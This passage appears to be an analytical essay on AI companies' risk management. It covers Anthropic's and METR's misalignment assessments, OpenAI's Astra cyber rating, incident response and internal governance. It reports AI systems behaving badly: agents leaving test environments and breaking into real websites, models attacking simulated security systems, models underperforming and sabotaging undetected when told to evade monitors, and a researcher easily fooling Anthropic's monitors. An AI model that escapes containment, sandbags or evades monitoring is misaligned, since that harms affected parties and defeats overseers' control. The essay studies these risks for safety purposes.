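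Anthropic is concerned here that a model could use its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen. A model could undermine safety research by holding back effort or by targeted sabotage. It could plant flaws in code or in the training data of later models. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

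The risk is the sum, over different kinds of misalignment, of three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic puts words in place of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely |
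| Unknown, severe, and present across many situations | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, and present only in certain situations | Included in the next column | Low | Likely |

Anthropic adds that its list of eight pathways is sufficient and that the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

Most of this depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to work against the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, finding no evidence of a hidden danger is a good reason to think there is none. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims fail if this one is false.

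Anthropic gives four arguments against misalignment that is widespread but unknown, and all four assume that the models lack strong covert capabilities. Individually, the arguments support ratings of "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely", and together they support "very unlikely". Suppose, with invented figures, that someone starts by giving such misalignment a 50% chance, and that each argument alone would lower it to 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. If the arguments are independent, together they lower it to about 1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities, which would make all four arguments worthless. The overall chance of misalignment is then about 6%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the shared assumption is false. More arguments that rely on this assumption would barely change the result, so Anthropic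 would learn more by testing the assumption.

Anthropic's evidence for the assumption is reasonable but weaker than it was. Tests suggest the models are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they do. But Anthropic disclosed that it had repeatedly and accidentally let the models' written reasoning influence their scores during training. This affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and Anthropic believes the mistake made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for oversight.

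Anthropic argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe because a model would have to misbehave many times to do serious damage, and the company would notice at least once. If it had a 30% chance of noticing each attempt, a model could make ten attempts without being noticed only about 3% of the time. Mowshowitz replies by citing Anthropic's own record. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and in three incidents broke into real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This is a strong objection because the calculation assumes that someone is checking for misbehavior.

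Mowshowitz also rejects the claim about widespread unknown misalignment. If Anthropic had failed to detect such misalignment, it would badly misunderstand its models, and there would be little reason to expect its safeguards to work. The list of eight pathways has a similar weakness, since showing that a company has prepared for eight dangers is little evidence that it is ready for a ninth.

### What Anthropic admits and leaves out

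Anthropic concedes four limitations in its misalignment argument. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. They may also recognise tests more often than it thinks, and so behave better in them. Finally, misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Mowshowitz complains that the company admits such points in one place but doesn't change its conclusions elsewhere.

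The document did not draw on the transcripts of the AISI incident, which involved one of the two models central to its argument, because Anthropic had not yet reviewed them. Anthropic published its review on 23 October, ten weeks after the document appeared. It could have delayed the misalignment rating or marked it as provisional.

The public version also leaves some material out. Anthropic had Claude review the misalignment argument and published the review, which suggests that the company has for now withheld an entire passage on its monitoring tests. There is a good reason for secrecy here, because describing a safeguard's weaknesses could help someone defeat it. But the public can't check some of the evidence most relevant to whether Anthropic would notice a problem.

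### METR's questions

METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's risk ratings but doubted the arguments for them. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, and found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more critical of the February report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

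A correct risk rating supported by a poor argument is still a problem, because the company will use much the same argument for its next model, for which the same rating may be wrong.

By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which reads the document from a cybersecurity point of view, gives one reason for the lower confidence: the company's best tests of research tasks had saturated. On a newer test, made of problems that Anthropic's staff once had to diagnose, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%, so the test provides a quantitative key risk indicator. However, the scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of such problems, because Anthropic removed the ones that Mythos Preview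 could already solve reliably.

In its November review, METR accepted the low rating despite its doubts about whether the July models were still below the threshold. In August, Anthropic had described the threshold as only a possible early warning of a far more extreme danger, a year in which AI progress amounts to a scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times. On that view, a model can cross the threshold while the risk stays low, so the two organisations disagree less than it seems. But an early warning is useful only if the company announces when a model has crossed the threshold, and METR thought this might have happened without an announcement. Anthropic's announcement five days after the review was based on future models, so it leaves open whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

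*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it asked for no redactions. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic also gave METR a good deal of other private data. Wider access answers doubts about an argument better than a rebuttal would, because the critic can check the argument.

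### What "very low" means

Anthropic's overall ratings in August were these.

| Danger | Rating | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Up from very low |
| Automated research | Low | Less confidence than before |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Low, but not negligible | For non-novel weapons, Anthropic also changed its February rating from very low to low |
| Cyberattacks | No rating of its own | None |

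The last row is odd because Anthropic doesn't rate the danger of cyberattacks in its main risk document, yet that danger was its main reason for holding back Mythos Preview. Holding back the model was Anthropic's clearest act of restraint in 2026.

Mowshowitz finds no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium", and would have been inclined to call the misalignment risk medium. Anthropic's own system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was inconsistent at first, with the summary describing alignment risk as "low" and a later section calling it "very low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in the Risk Report. The system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, keeps that rating, which Anthropic attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

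In August, Anthropic still thought its arguments would probably support "very low" and said it chose "low" out of caution. But it rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which is part of the total, as low, so by its own ratings the total can't be "very low".

Readers can interpret a risk estimate very differently when it is given in words instead of numbers. If a developer writes that widespread hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from it, one reader might take these to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves a 2.25% chance of misalignment that the safeguards don't stop. Another might take them to mean 0.1% and 75%, which leaves a 0.025% chance, 90 times lower. Everyday words are also too coarse for the proposed limits. Most people would call a 0.1% chance very unlikely, but it is 100,000 times the limit Stuart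 Russell proposed for extinction risk.

Anthropic does give figures for novel biological weapons, and they show that such estimates are both useful and hard to make. According to Mowshowitz, it puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group. For ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest estimates Anthropic cites.

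Mowshowitz disputed each of these figures. He thinks the estimated chance of use is far too low, given how often dangerous material has escaped by accident, and asks how the chance of success can be stated without saying how much AI helps. Nobody could dispute a rating of "low" in such detail. But the estimated yearly risk ranges from 5 in a million to 2,000 in a million, a factor of 400, so it would not show whether the risk was below a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

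### Whether there was a limit to compare with

Anthropic has never set a maximum probability of harm, so it had no such limit to compare these ratings with. It did have capability thresholds, but it had rewritten two of them since the February report. The second rewrite, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect only a week before the date the assessment covers.

Anthropic weighs the harms and benefits of its work instead of setting a limit. It acknowledges that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere, because rivals copy its models, learn from its research and attract investment by pointing to its success. It weighs this against its safeguards, its support for some safety laws, its published research and the example it sets, and concludes that continuing to develop AI is justified. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the list but observes that Anthropic can't be objective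 about it. Anthropic also counts benefits when deciding whether to proceed, instead of when setting a limit. The misalignment rating rose in August, and Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly. Its policy didn't specify a rating that would have required it to slow down.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also proceed without stating a probability, though they organise the decision differently. OpenAI relies mainly on thresholds, as in its August statement on Astra. Once a model reaches a threshold, the decision depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimise" the risk, a phrase OpenAI does not define. Google DeepMind combines thresholds with safety cases, but gives no figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable in a safety case.

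Any of the three companies could improve on this without better science. Before its next assessment, a company could publish the range of probabilities that each of its risk ratings stands for, and say which rating would lead it to restrict a model, delay it or stop. If "low" meant between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, readers could ask whether the evidence supports that range and whether they accept that much risk. If the company couldn't defend a range that narrow, it would have to say so instead of writing "low".

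## Keeping risk within limits from training to retirement

A company's decision to proceed applies to the model, safeguards and users as they are at the time. All three can change later, and a model can also do harm before the company decides whether to release it. The company therefore has to check the model throughout its life, and at each check someone needs the authority to stop the work.

| Stage | What the company checks | What can go wrong | Who can halt the work |
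|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Forecast capabilities, limits, safeguards that must be ready | The forecast is too low | Executives who approve the training run |
| Training | Partly trained versions, security of the training computers | The model learns harmful behaviour or reaches outside systems | Training and security teams, automatic monitors |
| Internal deployment | Behaviour in the staff's real work | Sabotage, theft, research that outpaces safeguards | Executives, the board, automatic monitors |
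| Limited release | How safeguards hold up with a few real users | An approved user passes on access | The company, by closing accounts |
| General release | Whether the remaining risk is within the limit at full scale | Attackers find a way around the safeguards | The company, by restricting or closing the service |
| Updates | Whether earlier test results still apply | A new tool or feature makes them obsolete | Whoever approves the update |
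| Withdrawal | Whether users can switch and stored copies are secure | Stolen or published copies stay in use | The company or a government, but only for copies the company controls |

### Before the final training run

The final training run is the long, expensive one that produces the model a company intends to use. Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, want companies to do most of their risk management before it starts. A company doesn't need the finished model to set its risk tolerance, build risk models, choose thresholds for its risk and control indicators, or predict which safeguards it will need. Only open-ended testing and measurement of the risk indicators have to wait for the model. SaferAI points out that teams can do the early work alongside their work on capabilities, so it needn't delay the model.

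Safety staff are also more likely to be heard if they start work early. Before training starts, they can ask for different data or a smaller model. Afterwards, the company has already spent the money, and each week of extra safety work delays revenue.

To have safeguards ready in time, a company has to forecast what the model will be able to do. It can do this with scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the computing power used in training and a model's performance. Suppose, with invented figures, that three small versions of a model score 36%, 44% and 52% on a virology test, and that each used twice the computing power of the one before. If the final run doubles the power again, the forecast is 60%. In the earlier worked example, safeguards can fail at most once in 100 attempts for a model that scores 52%, but at most once in 1,000 for one that scores 60%. If the stronger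 safeguards take six months to build and the run takes three, the company should begin building them three months before the run. If it waits for the final score, it won't have adequate safeguards until six months after the model is finished.

The plan also has to cover uses the company doesn't intend. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially for frontier models, whose abilities depend on how people word requests and which tools they connect. Scaling laws don't account for such changes. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A company might assume in its risk model that an AI can help an attacker only with what it learned in training, but an attacker can give this kind of AI many scientific papers to work from. Open-ended testing is meant to catch such surprises, and the company then has to revise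 its risk model. If the safeguards prove inadequate, Campos and colleagues would have the company pause development.

OpenAI had to make some of these preparations for Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, after staff had already started working with the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It quickly paused internal activities involving the model that did not yet meet the stricter security controls it now thought necessary.

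### Training and tests that reached real systems

In a later stage of training called reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. If the tasks involve running software, a mistake in the set-up can let the model reach real computers. Tests of hacking ability carry the same danger, and in 2026 testers lost control of several of them.

In the best-known case, agents running on an OpenAI model left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that on 9 September Anthropic published an account of four incidents of its own, in which models acted without authorisation against real systems during exercises that should have been isolated. The companies were running these tests to learn how dangerous the models were, but the tests themselves did harm.

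OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that later tests found the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This implies that the agents in the test were running without those safeguards. One reason to test this way is that a filter can hide what a model can do. But a company that removes the filter needs another way to contain the model, such as running it on computers with no internet connection.

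After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. Smaller runs then resumed under stricter controls. OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher safety and security standards for them. It restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

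OpenAI also built a test from the incident. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong and simulated the surrounding security systems, to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that training can correct a known fault, but weaker evidence about faults nobody has seen yet.

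Mowshowitz argues that the Hugging Face case exposes a gap in Anthropic's analysis of misalignment, which covers deliberate harm but excludes honest mistakes. In Mowshowitz's reading, most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental, including damage to the training process. If that is right, a company that looks only for models working against it will miss some of the ways a training run can go wrong.

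### Internal deployment

Staff usually start using a new model before its release. They may give it access to source code, research results and large amounts of computing power before many outsiders have had a chance to find its faults. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. If such a model put a flaw into the code for training or monitoring, the flaw could affect every later model before any customer had seen the first one.

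With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review that takes place before staff use a model widely as an agent. Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use. Anthropic was concerned about long tasks carried out over a network, which are hard to test thoroughly in a short time.

A short review will also miss most rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, and the review covers 2,000 tasks. The review has about an 18% chance of catching the behaviour even once. If staff then give the model 100,000 tasks a week, they should expect about ten cases in the first week. The review is still a worthwhile check for obvious problems, but the company has to assume that it will find others during use.

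Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that companies should rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and permission that has to be renewed. A company might let 20 people use a new model for a week, on tasks without access to the training code, and then review the logs before giving access to 200. If permission expired every month, somebody would have to decide to continue. If it doesn't expire, the model stays in use unless someone makes the case for stopping it.

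OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a similar check, an alignment evaluation that Astra and models like it must pass before internal use. OpenAI also monitors everything these models do, including their written reasoning. The automatic monitors can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity before any person has looked at it.

Anthropic distinguishes monitoring after the event, such as automated log searches, from measures that block an action, such as isolated computing environments and code review. If a model is putting too little effort into safety research, searching the logs a day later may be enough, because the company can repeat the research. The same search would be too late if the model had copied itself to an outside computer. The company should therefore choose between the two according to whether it could undo the harm.

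Monitors can also fail. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to escape detection.

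That conclusion depends on models writing down what they plan to do. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, so the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. METR's result is reassuring about sabotage that takes long planning, but it may not apply to simpler sabotage by newer models.

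A company that ties its checks to release dates would miss models it never releases to the public. One example is Anthropic's Model 2, which Mowshowitz thinks may be the most capable model in the world. Outsiders learned of it from a document published a month after the date it describes.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold in practice

The more a company relies on its models for research, the faster it may produce stronger ones, and its safeguards may not keep up. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to warn of this, and the company can meet it if it expects AI to double the pace of progress. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had to describe the danger to investors as it prepared to go public.

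Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

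The Swedish site Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report, published on the eve of the share listing on 19 November, that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The summary doesn't name the part, but it was almost certainly the one for automated research, because Anthropic had declared that threshold met only days earlier.

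Activating this part of the policy did not require Anthropic to stop training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the policy Anthropic dropped in February, a model that reached certain thresholds would have stopped training unless the company could be certain it was safe. The current policy instead has a plan, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. The plan addresses a risk that Anthropic described to investors, that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work. But it relies on AI to monitor AI, and on 10 November Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

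Anthropic had very little room for error before it made the announcement. Its August assessment put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. They may well have been right, but no method measures research progress to within 1.5%. With a safety margin of 20%, Anthropic would have acted at 1.6.

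Measurements of progress also arrive late. A new model's test scores reflect research that its developers have already done, so by the time the scores show a doubling, the company has been working at the faster pace for a while. Acting on forecasts, as Anthropic did in November, avoids this delay. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, because the company redacted them to avoid helping competitors.

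On 18 November the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that such AI was its competitive advantage.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. The pause is a real sacrifice for a company that has just gone public, and it reduces the risk of misuse by customers. By itself, though, it does little about the danger the threshold is meant to address, because models speed up research when the company's own staff use them.

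Limiting that danger requires a rule about internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. One possible rule would require a fixed wait before a much stronger model can help build the next one. This would give a company time to find rare behaviour that a one-day review misses. It would also be easy to check, since the company would only need to record when each model began research work.

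Anthropic is also preparing its own framework for the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research as a separate problem from the release of dangerous models. If the framework arrives on time, it will still come more than two months after Anthropic declared the threshold met. Until then, Anthropic must use its judgement to decide whether to slow down. Its policy lets it pause whenever it thinks fit, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another commentary by Mowshowitz, says the chief scientist, chief executive, board and a separate trust can each veto big advances in capability.

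### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file,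 and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at this level during development as well as before release. The company divided the danger into criminals using the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. The second can happen inside the company, so OpenAI's first steps in August were to isolate test environments, encrypt the model's weights and monitor all its work as an agent.

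To limit criminal misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse forbidden requests, filtered requests and answers, and treated suspicious accounts more strictly. In tests that included attempts to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Protection therefore depends heavily on the filters and on closing accounts, for which OpenAI gave no comparable figures in its September statement.

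OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating and less than four weeks after first raising the possibility. Most users got a version with safeguards that OpenAI expected to block some legitimate work. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI limited one dangerous ability and sold the rest of the model widely. OpenAI's approach lets more people benefit, but it relies on filters to separate dangerous requests from others.

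The tests behind the rating measure what Astra can do, so they are evidence of its inherent risk. OpenAI's benchmark results are for Astra with the access meant for defenders, not the version most users get. OpenAI had to judge separately whether the safeguards left an acceptable residual risk, and the release depended on that judgment.

OpenAI's later evaluations show that it was right in August to treat Astra as a Critical-level model before it was sure. If it had waited to confirm the rating, it would have had to strengthen the safeguards in two days or postpone the release.

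### Monitoring and incident response after release

A company learns most about its safeguards once many people are using the model. OpenAI has added monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and says this takes significant computing power. The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions. If they detect signs that the model is doing something unauthorised, they pause the task, and a user of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may have to review the action before the task continues. For companies that connect to the model through their own software, the task stops.

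Asking the user makes sense if the model has overstepped its instructions, but is useless if the user is the attacker. It also becomes a nuisance if many of the monitor's alarms are false. Suppose a monitor checks 10 million tasks a day, of which ten are dangerous. If it catches nine of those and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000, it will stop about 10,000 harmless tasks a day. Users will soon learn to approve everything, and staff can't investigate that many alarms. The company can reduce the number of alarms with a second, more careful check. In 2024, Anthropic proposed having a cheap model scan conversations and a stronger one examine whatever looked suspicious.

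When a safeguard fails, the company has to contain the problem before it understands the cause. Under Anthropic's 2024 plan for jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards), staff would first apply a quick fix or, if none was available, change the model's standing instructions to reinforce its restrictions. They would then retrain the filters, test them against the new trick and pass difficult cases to people. OpenAI reruns every known jailbreak against new models to catch old weaknesses that return.

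The company should then look for the same fault elsewhere. Anthropic found its own test incidents that way, and might have found them sooner if it had routinely searched for unexpected internet connections. Companies can therefore learn more from incidents if they share them quickly, which the law now requires in some cases.

### When to assess a model again

The simplest trigger for a new assessment is a fixed schedule. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests every three months. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months so staff would not have to rush. The delay did little harm, but six months is a long time given that the view of one OpenAI model's cyber risk changed within days.

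A company should therefore also reassess risk when something changes, such as after a serious incident, a new jailbreak, a test result that contradicts the risk model, or a sign that more criminals are using AI. It should do the same when it adds features, even if the model stays the same. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card to cover Dots, agents that run all the time and use Astra. An agent that runs all the time has more opportunities to make a mistake than a chatbot that answers one question, and may make one when nobody is watching, so a company can learn little about the agent's risk by testing the chatbot.

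Triggers for reassessment work best if they are specific. A rule such as "reassess after a significant change" lets the team that wants to ship a feature decide what counts as significant. A company could instead require a new assessment whenever a model gains a new kind of access, such as sending email or making payments, or whenever better tools raise its score on a dangerous-capability test by five percentage points. It could also release the feature to a few users first and expand access only when the assessment is complete.

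### Withdrawal and open weights

If a model's risk turns out to be above the limit, the company can withdraw the model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can do this almost immediately, or it can first try a milder step, such as disabling one feature or restricting access to vetted users. A sudden withdrawal can itself cause harm if hospitals or power companies depend on the model, so customers need a tested replacement, which might be an older, less capable model. The company also has to guard or delete a retired model's weights, because a thief could still run them.

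These controls stop working once a company publishes a model's weights. Anyone can copy the file, and the copies run on computers the company doesn't control. The company can delete its download page, but it can't close an account, repair a filter or see what people are doing with the model. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company estimates a model's risk at 2 in a million a year, and that six months after release somebody finds a technique that raises it to 40 in a million a year. If the model runs on the company's computers and the company takes a month to withdraw it, the risk over that month is about 3 in a million. If the weights are public, the risk stays at 40 in a million a year for as long as the model is useful to attackers. Over five years, that comes to 200 in a million, about 60 times the risk when the company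 can withdraw the model in a month.

A company that plans to publish a model's weights has to assess the risk over the model's whole useful life, with a wider safety margin to allow for tools and techniques that don't exist yet. It also has to finish testing before release, because it can't act on anything it learns later. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publication, except that the company doesn't choose when it happens.

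Publishing weights still has benefits, because researchers can study the model closely and users can keep using it if its developer stops offering it. A company can keep much of this benefit by running the model as a closed service for a year or so and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming has happened. By then it will have evidence from real use, and rivals may offer stronger models that make the old one less attractive to attackers. Outside researchers have to wait, but the delay seems justified because nobody can reverse the release.

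## Who is responsible inside the company

The people who decide whether to release a model usually gain from releasing it, while most of the people it could harm have no connection with the company. Suppose a product manager will get a $500,000 bonus if a model launches this quarter, and the launch carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would also end the manager's career, at a personal cost of $5 million. The manager's expected loss from the disaster is $500, a thousandth of the bonus. Even a decent person could overestimate the case for launching under those incentives.

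Experience does little to correct this bias. If each risky launch has a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, about 999 out of 1,000 will end well, and a colleague who wanted to delay them will look wrong nearly every time.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have larger sums at stake. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the $83 offering price given by Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, each stake is worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but a 10% fall in the price would still reduce the value of the shares each plans to keep by about $400 million.

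### Three lines

Many companies handle this conflict by dividing risk management among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI developers. The first line is the research and product teams that create a risk, and they are responsible for keeping it within the limit. The second line is a risk function that gives those teams expert help and challenges their conclusions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board of directors.

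The teams that build the model keep responsibility for its risks because they know it best and can change it most easily. If the risk function took over their decisions, they would have less reason to think about safety, and nobody would be left to challenge its decisions. A clear division of responsibility also prevents dangers from going unaddressed, which can happen when two teams each assume the other is handling them.

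Schuett would make the manager of each AI product responsible for its risks at a large technology company, and the senior researcher in charge of each project responsible for its risks at a research laboratory. One executive above them should have ultimate responsibility, because sharing it between two people tends to dilute it. The legal department belongs to the first line, which owns the risk, if it makes the decisions, and to the second line, the risk function, if it only advises.

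Schuett advises against simply handing the risk function's duties to existing technical safety or policy teams, who rarely see risk management as their job. This advice is harder to follow at a frontier AI company, where those teams may be the only people who can judge whether a dangerous-capability test was sound. A common criticism of this governance model is that risk staff lack the skill to challenge the people they oversee. An AI company would probably have to recruit some of its risk staff from its safety researchers and have them report to a different manager.

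### A disputed release

The developer in the earlier examples may add no more than 5 in a million a year to the risk of a biological attack, and it doubles its estimates as a safety margin. Suppose the head of product, who owns this risk, estimates that a new model would add 2 in a million. Doubled, this is 4 in a million, which is within the limit. The estimate assumes that safeguards fail in one plot out of 1,000, as they did in tests of the company's chat app.

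The risk function points out that other companies will also connect the model to their own software, where some account checks don't apply. It runs its own tests and finds that safeguards there fail in one plot out of 250. If half of all plotters used that route, the estimate would rise to 5 in a million, or 10 with the margin. The head of product replies that only about 5% of plotters would make the effort, which would put the estimate at 4.6 in a million with the margin, still under the limit.

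No test can settle this, because it depends on what unknown criminals would do. The dispute goes to a committee of senior managers, where the chief executive and most of the others agree with the head of product. The chief risk officer appeals the decision to the board's risk committee, and the launch stops until that committee has met. The directors read both estimates and allow the company to release the chat app at once. The company may not open the model to other companies' software until the safeguards work as well there as in the app.

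Three months later, internal audit checks whether the company obeyed. It finds that 40 business customers with early access never lost their connection. The auditors report this directly to the board, because the head of product should have closed those connections and the chief risk officer should have noticed they were open.

The chief risk officer could appeal after losing the vote, and the appeal halted the launch. Without the halt, the model might have been on sale before the directors met. The company would also benefit from a rule for disagreements that evidence can't resolve, such as using the higher estimate until someone can support the lower one.

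### What power each role needs

Five roles took part in that decision, and each needs different powers.

| Role | Information | Resources | Power over a release | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Test results and incident reports | A budget for safeguards | Can delay their own product | A bonus that doesn't depend on the launch date |
| Chief risk officer | The same data as the risk owner, without having to ask the owner for it | Testers and computing power of their own | A veto, or a halt until the board decides | Only the board can dismiss them or cut their pay |
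| Management risk committee | Written estimates from both sides | Can move staff to safety work | Decides, within limits the board has approved | A written record of who voted for what |
| Board risk committee | Direct reports from the chief risk officer and internal audit | Can hire outside experts | The final decision | Members with no financial stake in the launch |
| Internal audit | Any record, system or member of staff | A budget set by the board | None | Only the board can dismiss its head |

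The risk owner is the named person responsible for a particular danger. This person needs the authority to postpone a launch. Otherwise, the company has assigned blame for the danger without giving anyone the power to manage it.

The chief risk officer leads the risk function. A veto would give the officer the most power, but also a reason to block anything doubtful, since a blocked model cannot cause a scandal. Letting the officer halt a release until the board decides avoids much of that problem and still prevents the chief executive from ignoring an objection. This works only if the directors can meet within days and understand the dispute.

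The management risk committee brings together the executives whose departments a decision affects. It can settle most disagreements quickly, but many of its members want the product to succeed. The board's risk committee, a small group of directors who approve the limits and hear appeals, should therefore make the final decision on the most severe risks.

Internal audit has no power over a release because, if it did, it would later have to audit its own decision. Its influence depends on what information it can access and whom it can report to.

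### What internal audit would do at an AI company

Part-time directors rely on the company's executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that internal audit can correct this. The chief risk officer reports the size of a risk to the board, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that figure. As an example of what can go wrong without such information, Schuett cites the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information from them and even lied. Altman returned within days, and several directors left. Schuett concedes that nobody can say what internal audit would have changed.

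Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what the auditors could examine.

| Object of the audit | Questions for the auditors | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|
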